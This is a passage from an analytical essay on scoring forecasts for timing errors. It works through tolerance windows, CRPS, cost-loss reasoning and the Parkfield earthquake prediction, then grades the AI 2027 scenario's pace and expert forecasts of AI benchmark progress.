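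Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask about fixed dates and hold back each score until its date arrives, even if the event has already happened. This removes the incentive because yes and no answers are then scored on the same day. Asking about several dates approximates a full distribution, as the yearly deadlines do in the running example. For the method to work there, forecasters would have to wait until the end of 2030 for their scores on that year's deadline, although everyone knew the answer in 2028. The method loses some detail between the dates, and forecasters may stop caring about the last date if it is too far away.

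Another option is to offer no rewards or scores. That also removes the reason to be accurate, and forecasters would still have reputations to consider, which mattered on Metaculus even though most predictions there earned no money. The last option is to collect forecasts as usual and then correct them for the estimated bias. To do this, the grader would need to know how much each forecaster had exaggerated, but the data never include forecasters' honest beliefs.

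None of these remedies applies to forecasts made outside a formal contest. A commentator who publicly predicts an AI milestone for 2027 gets credit the day it happens, but one who says it won't happen before 2035 has to wait until 2035, when few people may remember the forecast.

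## Deciding how much lateness to forgive

With every method described so far, someone has to decide how much a timing error should matter. The fractions skill score (FSS) has a window width, the wind-power scores have a time buffer, and optical flow has a maximum search distance. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has no window, but a grader who uses it on single dates accepts that a forecast that is a year early is as bad as one that is a year late.

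The amount of lateness forgiven can change which model scores best. In *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, Fang, Zha and Di (2025) trained a language model to predict how long disruptions on New York's public transport would last from the text of service alerts, giving it partial credit for near misses. Its share of predictions within five minutes of the true duration was 35% higher than the strongest alternative's, but conventional statistical methods had lower average error.

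### What a lucky guess would score

Suppose an event is equally likely to happen in any of ten years, and someone guesses a year at random. There are 100 equally likely combinations of guess and outcome. The years match in 10 of them and are one year apart in another 18. A tolerance window of one year either side therefore gives the guesser a hit 28% of the time. A window of two years either side raises this to 44%, and three years to 58%.

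The grader therefore has to give the baseline the same window as the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster dates 20 milestones and gets 10 of them right to within a year, while random guessing would get 28% right. The forecaster's skill relative to random guessing is (0.50 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.31. If the grader widens the window to two years, the forecaster gets 12 hits, but skill falls slightly to (0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.29 because the hit rate from random guessing rises to 44%.

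The running example has only six possible years, so a random guess lands within a year of the event 44% of the time. A's near miss is therefore weak evidence that A knows anything about AI.

Random guessing is also too easy a baseline when everyone already knows roughly where or when events are likely. In *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, Jackson discusses a method that apparently predicted 39 of 44 strong earthquakes with alarms covering only 20% of the available space and time. But most strong earthquakes happen in a small part of the map, so someone who declared alarms at random times in the most active places would also have had some success. For AI milestones, a comparable baseline would be the year in which the current trend, if extended, reaches the milestone.

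### Two years off, over three years or twenty

A forecast of three years for something that takes five is off by two years, as is a forecast of 20 years for something that takes 22, but the first misjudges the pace badly and the second is very good. The table compares three ways of expressing such errors, with negative numbers for forecasts that were too early. The relative error, which WRES calculates for flood peaks, is the timing error divided by the actual wait. The logarithmic error is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the forecast wait to the actual wait, so an error of 1 means the forecast wait was twice as long as the actual wait.

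| Forecast wait | Actual wait | Absolute error (years) | Relative error | Logarithmic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5 years | −2 | −0.40 | −0.74 |
| 20 years | 22 years | −2 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| 3 years (A, writing in 2024) | 4 years | −1 | −0.25 | −0.42 |
| 10 years | 20 years | −10 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 20 years | 10 years | +10 | +1 | +1 |

The relative error penalizes late forecasts more than early ones, which gives forecasters a reason to name early dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks a capability is equally likely to take two, four or eight years. Forecasting four years gives an average relative error of 0.50, ignoring signs, but forecasting two years lowers it to 0.42. Under the logarithmic error, four years is the best forecast, with an average error of 0.67 compared with 1 for two years.

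The logarithmic error exaggerates small errors at short range. If a forecaster says one month and the event takes three, the error is 1.58 in size, compared with 1 if the forecaster says ten years and the event takes 20. A grader can avoid this by treating every wait shorter than, say, a year as one year.

A tolerance window can also be a ratio. If the grader accepts any actual wait within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast, a three-year forecast gets credit for anything from 2 to 4.5 years, and a 20-year forecast for anything from about 13 to 30 years. A 17-year window is easy to hit by luck, so the grader needs to score the baseline with the same window.

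The logarithmic error is better for judging how well someone understands the pace of progress. It is less useful to people who have to act on a date, because a year of unnecessary spending costs them the same whether the forecast was made three or 20 years ago.

### Who pays for being early or late

Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to analyse whether to protect against a forecast event. A user can pay a cost *K* for protection or risk a loss *L* if the event happens. Protection is worth buying when the probability of the event is higher than *K*/*L*. Baldwin and Kain describe a comparison by Thornes and Stephenson of two companies that forecast slippery roads for a city. One predicted slippery roads 1.8 times as often as they occurred, and the other predicted them as often as they occurred. The second scored better on accuracy measures, but the first saved the city more money.

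Someone using a forecast about an AI capability has to decide when to start preparing for it. For example, a bank might need defences against the capability that cost $1 million a year, and lose $5 million for each year it lacks them after the capability arrives. A retailer might want to use the same capability to serve customers. Being ready costs the retailer $4 million a year, and it loses $5 million in business for each year it isn't ready after the capability arrives. Both plan by calendar year, and the capability arrives in 2028.

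Someone who follows A prepares from 2027, and someone who follows B doesn't prepare at all. Someone who follows C starts preparing once the probability that the capability will have arrived by the end of the year exceeds *K*/*L*. That threshold is 20% for the bank, which prepares from 2026, and 80% for the retailer, which prepares from 2029. The table gives the total cost from 2025 to 2030.

| Forecast followed | Bank ($ million) | Retailer ($ million) |
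|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast (2028) | 3 | 12 |
| A: 2027 | 4 | 16 |
| B: not by 2030 | 15 | 15 |
| C: 25% a year, 2026 to 2029 | 5 | 13 |
| A forecast of 2029 | 7 | 13 |

Compared with a perfect forecast, being a year early costs the bank $1 million and being a year late costs it $4 million; for the retailer, the figures are reversed. The bank would have done best with A and very badly with B. The retailer would have done slightly better with B than with A, even though B was wrong about whether the capability would arrive at all.

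No single tolerance window suits both the bank and the retailer. If the grader doesn't know who will use the forecast, the CRPS is a reasonable compromise. If many users have the same *L* and their ratios *K*/*L* are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average extra cost compared with a perfect forecast is 0.5 times *L* for those who follow A, 1.5 times for B and 0.19 times for C. Each multiple of *L* is half of that forecaster's CRPS. The CRPS treats early and late errors alike because it averages over both kinds of user.

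This works only if the forecaster gives probabilities, because a single date forces the bank and the retailer to act in the same year. Jackson recommends probabilities for a similar reason, which is that they separate testing a scientific theory from deciding when to raise an alarm.

### Warnings before and after a solar flare

When all the users would rather be early, a grader can build that preference into the score. Guastavino, Piana and Benvenuto (2021), in *Bad and good errors*, count hits, misses and false alarms as usual, but they give each error a weight that depends on what happened around it:

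| Weight | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | The event comes one step later | The forecaster raised an alarm one step earlier |
| 2/3 | The event comes two steps later | The forecaster raised an alarm two steps earlier |
| 1 | The only nearby event has already happened | The only nearby alarm came afterwards |
| 2 | There is no event nearby | There is no alarm nearby |

The grader chooses how many steps count as nearby. To show the effect of the weights, Guastavino and colleagues invented four forecasts, each with 11 hits, 3 misses, 7 false alarms and 43 correct negatives. All four have a true skill statistic (the share of events caught minus the share of quiet periods with a false alarm) of 0.65. With the weights, the scores range from 0.49 for a forecast whose false alarms were all far from any event to 0.80 for one whose false alarms mostly came just before events.

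In the running example, A's false alarm and miss count 1/2 each, for a total of 1. B's miss counts 2. Forecasting 2029 would also total 2, so being a year late is as bad as predicting nothing. This scoring would suit the bank better than the retailer.

Guastavino and colleagues then used the weighted score to build a warning system for solar flares, bursts of energy from the Sun that can disrupt conditions in space near Earth. A neural network estimated the chance of a flare in the next 24 hours, and they used the score to set how high that chance had to be to trigger an alarm. For the strongest class of flare, choosing thresholds by the weighted score instead of the ordinary one reduced false alarms from 31 to 20. Both versions caught the two flares that occurred.

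Better timing doesn't explain this improvement. The original 31 false alarms have a total weight of 60.5, which is possible only if exactly one of them came a step before a flare. The 20 remaining false alarms have a total weight of 40, so each had the full weight of 2 and none was near a flare. The new version therefore eliminated the only false alarm that the weights were meant to penalise less. For the weakest class of flare, false alarms rose from 30 to 32 while misses fell from 3 to 2.

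A larger test on hourly air pollution in Beijing gives the method more support. False alarms fell from 785 to 400, while hits stayed at 143 and misses at 5. The average weight of a false alarm also fell, from 1.79 to 1.63, so the remaining false alarms were somewhat closer to real pollution episodes.

### The Parkfield earthquake

Parkfield is a small town on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) forecast the next one for the beginning of 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5.2 years, and concluded that it should come before 1993.

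The interval was this narrow because Bakun and Lindh left the 1934 earthquake out of the calculation. It struck roughly a decade too early to fit the pattern, and they suggested that a smaller earthquake nearby had triggered it. In their model, an earthquake could come early but never late. Both worked for the US Geological Survey (USGS), which paid, together with the state of California, for a dense network of instruments to record the predicted earthquake.

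No such earthquake came before the window closed. On 28 September 2004, a magnitude 6.0 earthquake broke the same section of the fault, almost 17 years after the forecast date. The relative error depends on the starting point. Counting from publication in August 1985, the forecast wait was 2.4 years and the actual wait was 19.1 years, eight times as long. Counting from the 1966 earthquake, the forecast wait was 21.5 years and the actual wait was 38.3 years, 1.8 times as long. A grader who uses relative or logarithmic errors has to specify the starting point as well as the window.

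Two days after the earthquake, USGS (2004) issued a press release whose title described it as "Fulfilling USGS' Parkfield Forecast". California's seismic network (CISN), of which USGS is a member, was more careful. Its *Comparison with the forecast* credits the forecast with the right place and magnitude but says that the timing "clearly failed". It also notes that the 2004 earthquake ruptured the fault in the opposite direction from those of 1934 and 1966 and had no foreshock, whereas each of the earlier two followed a magnitude 5 foreshock by 17 minutes. According to CISN, the 2004 earthquake was not late by current models, which allow for more variation between intervals. This favours the newer models, since Bakun and Lindh's model ruled out late earthquakes.

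Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, call the forecast unsuccessful for reasons beyond the date. The earthquake differed in character from the one forecast, the forecast was too vague in several respects, and a simple model with no regular cycle would also have led people to expect such an event.

With a window wide enough to count the 2004 Parkfield earthquake as a hit, anyone who knew only the average interval between earthquakes there would probably have scored a hit too. Jackson calculates that if earthquakes strike Parkfield at random, once every 22 years on average, the chance of at least one in any ten-year window is 37%. The same formula gives a 60% chance for the 20 years from 1985 to 2004.

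The 95% probability was a separate mistake. Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, estimated that without the special explanation for 1934, the forecast would have given about 60%, plus or minus 20 points, to the years from 1985 to 1993. On whether the earthquake would happen before 1993, a forecast of 95% gets a Brier score of 0.90, compared with 0.36 for 60% and 0.14 for Jackson's 37%. A wider distribution with the same peak in 1988 would have received a much smaller penalty.

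An outside panel judged the forecast less harshly because it considered what the forecast was for. Its report, USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, treats the date as less important than whether Parkfield was still the best place in the United States to record a moderate earthquake at close range. The panel thought it was. It cited estimates of about 10% a year for the chance of an earthquake and recommended keeping the instruments running, since continuing would add little to what the experiment had already cost. At that rate, the chance of an earthquake by September 2004 was about 70%. One occurred that month, and the instruments recorded it.

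The forecast was right about the place, so it was valuable to the researchers even though the date was 17 years off. Like the bank, they could prepare cheaply and had a great deal to lose by missing the event. A family that had moved away in 1987 to avoid the earthquake would have good reason to call the same forecast a failure. The panel also criticized the forecast, saying that Bakun and Lindh should have included the chance that their model was wrong, which would have widened the window.

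### The running example under five scores

The table below scores the three forecasters in five ways. The "within one year" column shows the share of each forecaster's probability that fell within a year of 2028. The CRPS column uses yearly deadlines up to 2030. The fourth row is a chance baseline that gives each of the six years the same probability.

| | Yearly cells (lower is better) | Within one year (higher is better) | FSS, three years (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
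|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2027 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | −∞ |
| B: not by 2030 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −∞ |
| C: 25% a year, 2026 to 2029 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.375 | −1.39 |
| Equal chance for all six years | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.53 | −1.79 |
| Order of A, B and C | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, A, B | C, A, B | C, then A and B tied |

With yearly cells, A comes last because of the double penalty. The one-year window moves A to first, because 2027 gets full credit and C loses the 25% it placed on 2026. The window also rewards false certainty. If C's true probabilities are equal across the four years, reporting them gives an expected score of 0.625, while putting 100% on 2027 gives 0.75.

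C overtakes A on the three-year FSS because credit now falls with distance. A's forecast is a year off, while C has some probability on 2028 and most of the rest on the years next to it. The CRPS produces the same order, but it also reflects how long B stayed wrong. On the log score, A falls back into a tie with B because both gave 2028 no chance. If A had given 2028 even a 5% chance, A would have scored −3.00 and B alone would have ranked last.

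C beats the chance baseline in every column, but A beats it only in the column with the one-year window. In the other columns, A was close but its certainty about one year still scored worse than treating all six years as equally likely. The comparison is slightly unfair to A, because the baseline assumes the capability will arrive by 2030.

Whether A or B ranks higher depends entirely on how they are scored, so a grader who already knows the outcome can choose the winner. Someone who favored A would pick the one-year window, someone who favored B would pick the yearly cells, and both could give good reasons. Jackson warns of the same temptation when an earthquake falls just outside the predicted area and people want to move the boundary or adjust the data. The remedy is to allow no adjustments after the test begins, except under rules written beforehand.

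Even a small adjustment to the window after the outcome is known can make random guesses look skilled. Suppose a grader promises to allow errors of up to one year but extends the limit to two whenever a forecast misses by exactly two. With ten possible years, a random guesser would then get a hit 44% of the time, compared with 28% under the original window. The grader should therefore publish the window, the starting point for relative errors and the weights for early and late before anyone knows the answer. If the forecast has users as different as the bank and the retailer, the grader can commit to several scores and report them all.

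One critic of the Parkfield forecast decided how to judge a late earthquake 11 years before it came. Savage (1993) argued in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* that even if the earthquake came in the near future, simpler hypotheses would explain it better than Bakun and Lindh's model.

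## AI 2027 graded by the pace of events

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story that gives dates for future developments in AI, on 3 April 2025. During 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The story includes figures for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, partly so that people could check years later who had been right. The authors wrote it one period at a time, then scrapped the draft and started over. They called the final version their best guess, though only one of many possible futures.

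A November 2025 note in *AI 2027* says that its authors had considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027* says that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept the story in 2027 because it was still his most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change".

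A scenario built by choosing the most likely next step each time will usually run ahead of events, even if it gets every step right. Readers discussing *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, explained that a step can't finish much faster than expected but can take far longer. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with a 75% chance of taking two months and a 25% chance of taking six. The most likely path takes 20 months, but the average is 30, so events would typically move at about two thirds of the scenario's speed. Eli Lifland, another AI 2027 author, replied that they had also tried to keep the whole story plausible, rather than simply choosing the most likely next step each time.

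### Turning dates into a pace

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) sets out the authors' own grading method:

1. Write a detailed scenario with dates.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the scenario. If they are, estimate how fast they are moving compared with it.
4. Speed up or slow down the forecast for the remaining years to match.

The third step is to calculate the pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. For an event with a date, this is the predicted wait divided by the actual wait. Forecaster A, writing in 2024, predicted a wait of three years and the actual wait was four, so the multiplier is 0.75.

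OpenAI's valuation is an example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reach $500 billion that June, and OpenAI reached it in October. Counting to the middle of each month, the predicted wait was 73 days and the actual wait was 195, which gives a pace multiplier of 0.37. Since neither date is exact, the multiplier could be from 0.28 to 0.49, depending on the days chosen in those two months. According to Lifland, the project's own grade was 0.44, which is within that range.

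A few months later, Lifland wrote that valuations were about on trend, close to the $1 trillion the scenario has for April 2026. A private company's valuation moves in jumps because it changes mainly when the company raises money. As with benchmark records, the grade therefore depends heavily on which day someone checks.

### The grades for 2025

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. The data stopped at the end of 2025, so the grades cover only nine months.

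| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| Coding time horizon | Two versions of the forecast | Steady growth | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.16 |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
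| Compute | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace | No single figure |
| Research uplift | Rising from early 2025 | Rising from a lower level | 0.17 |

The SWE-bench figure is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain, 2.5 points out of 13. Measured by date instead, the pace was below 0.33, because the best score was still 81% at the end of 2025 and a rise due in about three months was taking more than nine. The revenue figure follows from Lifland's remark that revenue and valuation together averaged 80%.

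The largest training run was the possible exception for compute. The project's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. Companies rarely publish these figures, so the project said its estimate was extremely uncertain.

The coding time horizon comes from METR, a research group that tests AI models. It measures how long a skilled person would take to do the programming tasks that a model can complete with a given success rate, here 80%. It has two grades because the graph the authors had shared contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of their April 2025 model in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027. Anyone who relied on the published graph would have good reason to use the lower figure.

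The curves also diverge over time. On the older model's AI 2027 path, the time horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. On a path that the authors later drew by hand to match the same scenario, it reaches about a year, some 17 times as long. A grader at the end of 2026 could therefore call the same measurement far ahead or far behind, depending on the path used. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, which also makes the measurement less certain.

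Research uplift is how much AI speeds up the work of improving AI software. After AI 2027 came out, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025.

Revising the starting value can change the grade. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 in nine months, and the authors later decided that it had risen from 1.0 to 1.2. The pace is 0 if progress is measured from the original starting value of 1.2, but 1 if it is measured from the revised value of 1.0. In their actual grading, the authors used the original value, which they argue may be too harsh. In the example, the whole curve is nine months late but rises at the predicted speed. A pace multiplier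 can't describe that kind of error, because it is only meaningful if the forecast and events started from the same point.

### Averaging the grades

The overall figure of 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. The project averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Without grouping by category, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

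The difference arises largely because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Suppose all seven had a pace of 1, and four other categories had two predictions each, all with a pace of 0.5. The average over predictions would be 0.73, but the average over categories would be 0.60. The authors preferred to average over categories because most of their uncertainty about dates concerns how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, and they could track capabilities directly. That reason is sensible, and their choice gave them a worse grade. A grader who wanted a better grade could have defended averaging over predictions by arguing that each should count equally.

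Averaging multipliers also makes progress look faster than it was. The multipliers for valuation (0.44) and revenue (1.16) average 0.80. But a pace of 0.44 means waiting 2.27 times as long as predicted, and a pace of 1.16 means waiting 0.86 times as long. These waits average 1.57 times the prediction, which corresponds to a pace of 0.64. Averaging the waits is more appropriate because the fourth step of the method uses the multiplier to work out how much longer people will have to wait.

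### The August regrading

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. Public awareness of AI had the worst result, with no progress in the survey they had chosen. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

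Some of the improvement since February was probably real, because valuations had caught up with the scenario and revenue had moved further ahead of it. But the AI Futures Project had also changed the set of predictions. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, left out one about the leading Chinese company's compute for lack of data, and split research uplift into separate estimates for public and internal AI models.

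Removing SWE-bench raises the average because that prediction had done badly. If the 15 predictions in February averaged 0.75 and SWE-bench scored 0.19, the other 14 averaged 0.79. Removing compute predictions that were on pace lowers the average. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore can't show how much progress sped up between February and August. The grader would have to score the same predictions on both dates to measure that.

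Whether to remove old predictions depends on the purpose of the grade. A benchmark result from mid-2025 is weak evidence of how fast AI was progressing in August 2026, so it makes sense to leave it out of an estimate of current speed. But a grade of the scenario as a forecast should include it, because otherwise a forecaster's early mistakes disappear from the record.

### Outside checks

*Checking in on AI-2027* gave a more favorable assessment in October 2025, finding that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, about a month late. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on 29 September, three points below the prediction. On OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, the scenario predicted 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62%, and another system scored 70% on 3 October.

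Readers disputed both comparisons. The 82% came from having the model make many attempts in parallel and choosing among them, which the official record may not allow. The OSWorld scores came from a revised version of the test, but the scenario had referred to the original.

They also disagreed about how much a month matters. The scenario was about four months old when the predictions fell due, so a prediction that took five months to come true implies a pace of 0.8. One reader calculated that SWE-bench scores had risen by two points a month instead of the predicted three, a pace of 0.67, even if parallel attempts counted. Much the same data can be described as a month's delay or as a slower pace, but the two descriptions lead to very different expectations. If events stay one month behind, something due in January 2027 will happen in February, but at a pace of 0.8 it will happen in June.

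A survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides a baseline for OSWorld. Its median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, and the actual score was 72.6%. The typical respondent therefore expected too little progress, while AI 2027 expected too much by a date several months earlier. On SWE-bench, the survey's forecast of 88% was too high.

About a year after publication, an independent online tracker had sorted 53 of the scenario's predictions by status: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. The tracker's creator counted the first three groups, 51% of the total, as successes and called this broadly in line with the authors' 65%. But the 65% is the speed of events relative to the scenario, not the share of predictions that succeeded. If every prediction came true one month late, none would be on time, but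 the pace over two years would still be 96% of the scenario's.

The share also depends on which predictions count as tested. It rises from 51% to 61% without the nine that nobody could test yet, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well. The labels do show that some predictions came true early, which can't be seen from the average. The tracker's creator found that most capability predictions were running late, while several about security and government were early.

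### From a pace to a date

The fourth step of the authors' method turns the multiplier into new dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts from about January to December 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those waits by 0.65 gives December 2027 and June 2029, which matches the authors' own result of late 2027 to mid-2029. The other averages from the February grading give different dates:

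| Average used | Pace multiplier | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest result | 0.58 | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| Overall figure | 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of 15 predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of 15 predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average moves the start by 11 months and the end by 17, with no change in the evidence.

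The authors didn't expect the pace to stay constant, because they thought the computing power used for training and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly in future. They adjusted their forecasting model until its takeoff matched the dates from the 65% pace, then added this slowdown, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model left out AI's effect on hardware research, which would make the takeoff faster.

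In August, they estimated that an "Automated Coder" would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%. The leading company has an Automated Coder when it would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Both dates are consistent with the scenario reaching that point around December 2026, 20 months after publication. Those 20 months become about 27 at a pace of 75% and about 33 at 60%.

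The forecasters gave this calculation little weight. Kokotajlo moved his forecast forward by only one month because of it, to a median of November 2027. Lifland's median was January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's January 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for other reasons.

### When the pace changed

In AI 2027, AI begins to accelerate AI research in 2026, and the acceleration grows through 2027. A pace measured in 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to the later part of the scenario. One reader of the October 2025 review pointed out that if progress depends on reaching certain capabilities first, small delays could add up. Progress could also outpace the scenario if AI begins to speed up research sooner than predicted.

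New evidence came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal information from Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

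METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this guess in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Reaching that level therefore took 19 months instead of the scenario's 24, a pace multiplier of 1.26. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model forecast, they had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%.

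The estimate is based on one company, and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The five-month lead could shrink considerably if the true acceleration is near the bottom of the range.

The estimate also can't be compared directly with the earlier grade of 0.17 for research uplift, because making all AI progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. Still, it is strong evidence against assuming a constant pace. In August, Kokotajlo projected a 75% pace into 2027, and by November the authors believed the part of the scenario they cared about most was ahead of schedule.

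They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can shift such dates dramatically.

### One clock for every prediction

A single pace multiplier also assumes that everything in the scenario speeds up or slows down together. When an exact date is unknown, the table uses the middle of the period.

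| Event | Date in AI 2027 | Actual date | Timing error | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 months too early | 0.37 |
| An AI system scores 65% on OSWorld | August 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 1.6 months too early | 0.73 |
| AI speeds up AI progress 1.7 times | April 2027 | November 2026 | 5 months too late | 1.26 |
| AI finds thousands of unknown software flaws | Early 2027 | April 2026 | 10 months too late | 1.85 |

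The last event refers to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The tracker's creator matched it to a fictional model in the scenario, but a stricter grader might reject the match. Without that event, the multipliers still range from 0.37 to 1.26, so their average would be a poor guide to the date of any particular event.

Dynamic time warping, which stretches one curve to fit another, makes a weaker assumption than a pace multiplier because it lets the speed vary, so the forecast can run slow in 2025 and fast in 2026. A pace multiplier is the special case in which the stretch is constant and both series start on the day of publication. The multiplier is harder to manipulate because it has only one number to adjust, but it can't show when the pace changed.

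Time warping still requires events to happen in the predicted order, and some of these didn't. In the scenario, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026, months before AI finds large numbers of software flaws. In reality, AI found the flaws in April 2026, and the authors wrote in August that the Chinese consolidation did not seem to have happened. Time warping can't put both events on the right dates, even though it lets the scenario's speed vary. A grader could instead calculate separate multipliers for capabilities, money, compute and government action, and apply each only to forecasts of that kind.

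## How early or late AI forecasts have been

A few people wrote *AI 2027*, whereas surveys and expert panels record the views of hundreds or thousands. AI progress has already passed many of their forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to advance too slowly. The public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

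Most of Todd's comparisons measure amplitude errors. To restate them as timing errors, a grader has to find out when AI reached each predicted score.

### FrontierMath

Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

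In the summer of 2025, the institute asked experts and members of the public to predict the highest score an AI model would achieve on FrontierMath by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. The best score when the institute drafted the question was 19%. The median expert predicted 31%, 55% and 75%, and the median member of the public predicted 27%, 38% and 50%. The highest score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd.

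The experts' first forecast was almost ten points too low, but its date was nearly right. The best score stayed at 29% from August until at least 10 November and then jumped, so AI passed the experts' 31% mark less than two months before the deadline. Their dates for 55% and 75% were much less accurate. AI passed both scores between January and September 2026. If the score rose in a straight line over those months, it passed 55% in March and 75% in June, 1.8 and 4.5 years before the experts' dates. The real score probably rose in jumps, but the error for 75% must be between 4.3 and 5 years.

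The experts did allow for faster progress, typically giving a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the start of 2031. But a simple linear trend would have beaten their central forecast. The best score had risen from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, or 1.8 points a month. Extending that line gives 75% in November 2027, which is 1.4 years too late. The median expert's timing error was 4.5 years, so their skill relative to the trend, measured by absolute error, is 1 − 4.5/1.4, or −2.2. Some panelists with low forecasts had argued that the fastest progress was already over.

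Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and reports forecasting 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The 32% was probably for 1 January 2026, because the question had no deadline at the end of 2026. In that case the forecast was less than two months late. If it was for the end of 2026, it was at least a year late. The 2030 forecast was far too slow on either reading. A straight line between Todd's two figures reaches 94% in October 2030, about four years after AI did. Todd's own estimate of the delay is "more than three years", which would fit a curve that flattens near the top.

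The 94% may also differ from the panel's official result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a revised set of problems, but the panel's rules call for a test on the original problems if the set changes. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the problems.

### Coding tests

The panel's largest timing error was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after it closed, five years earlier than predicted, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

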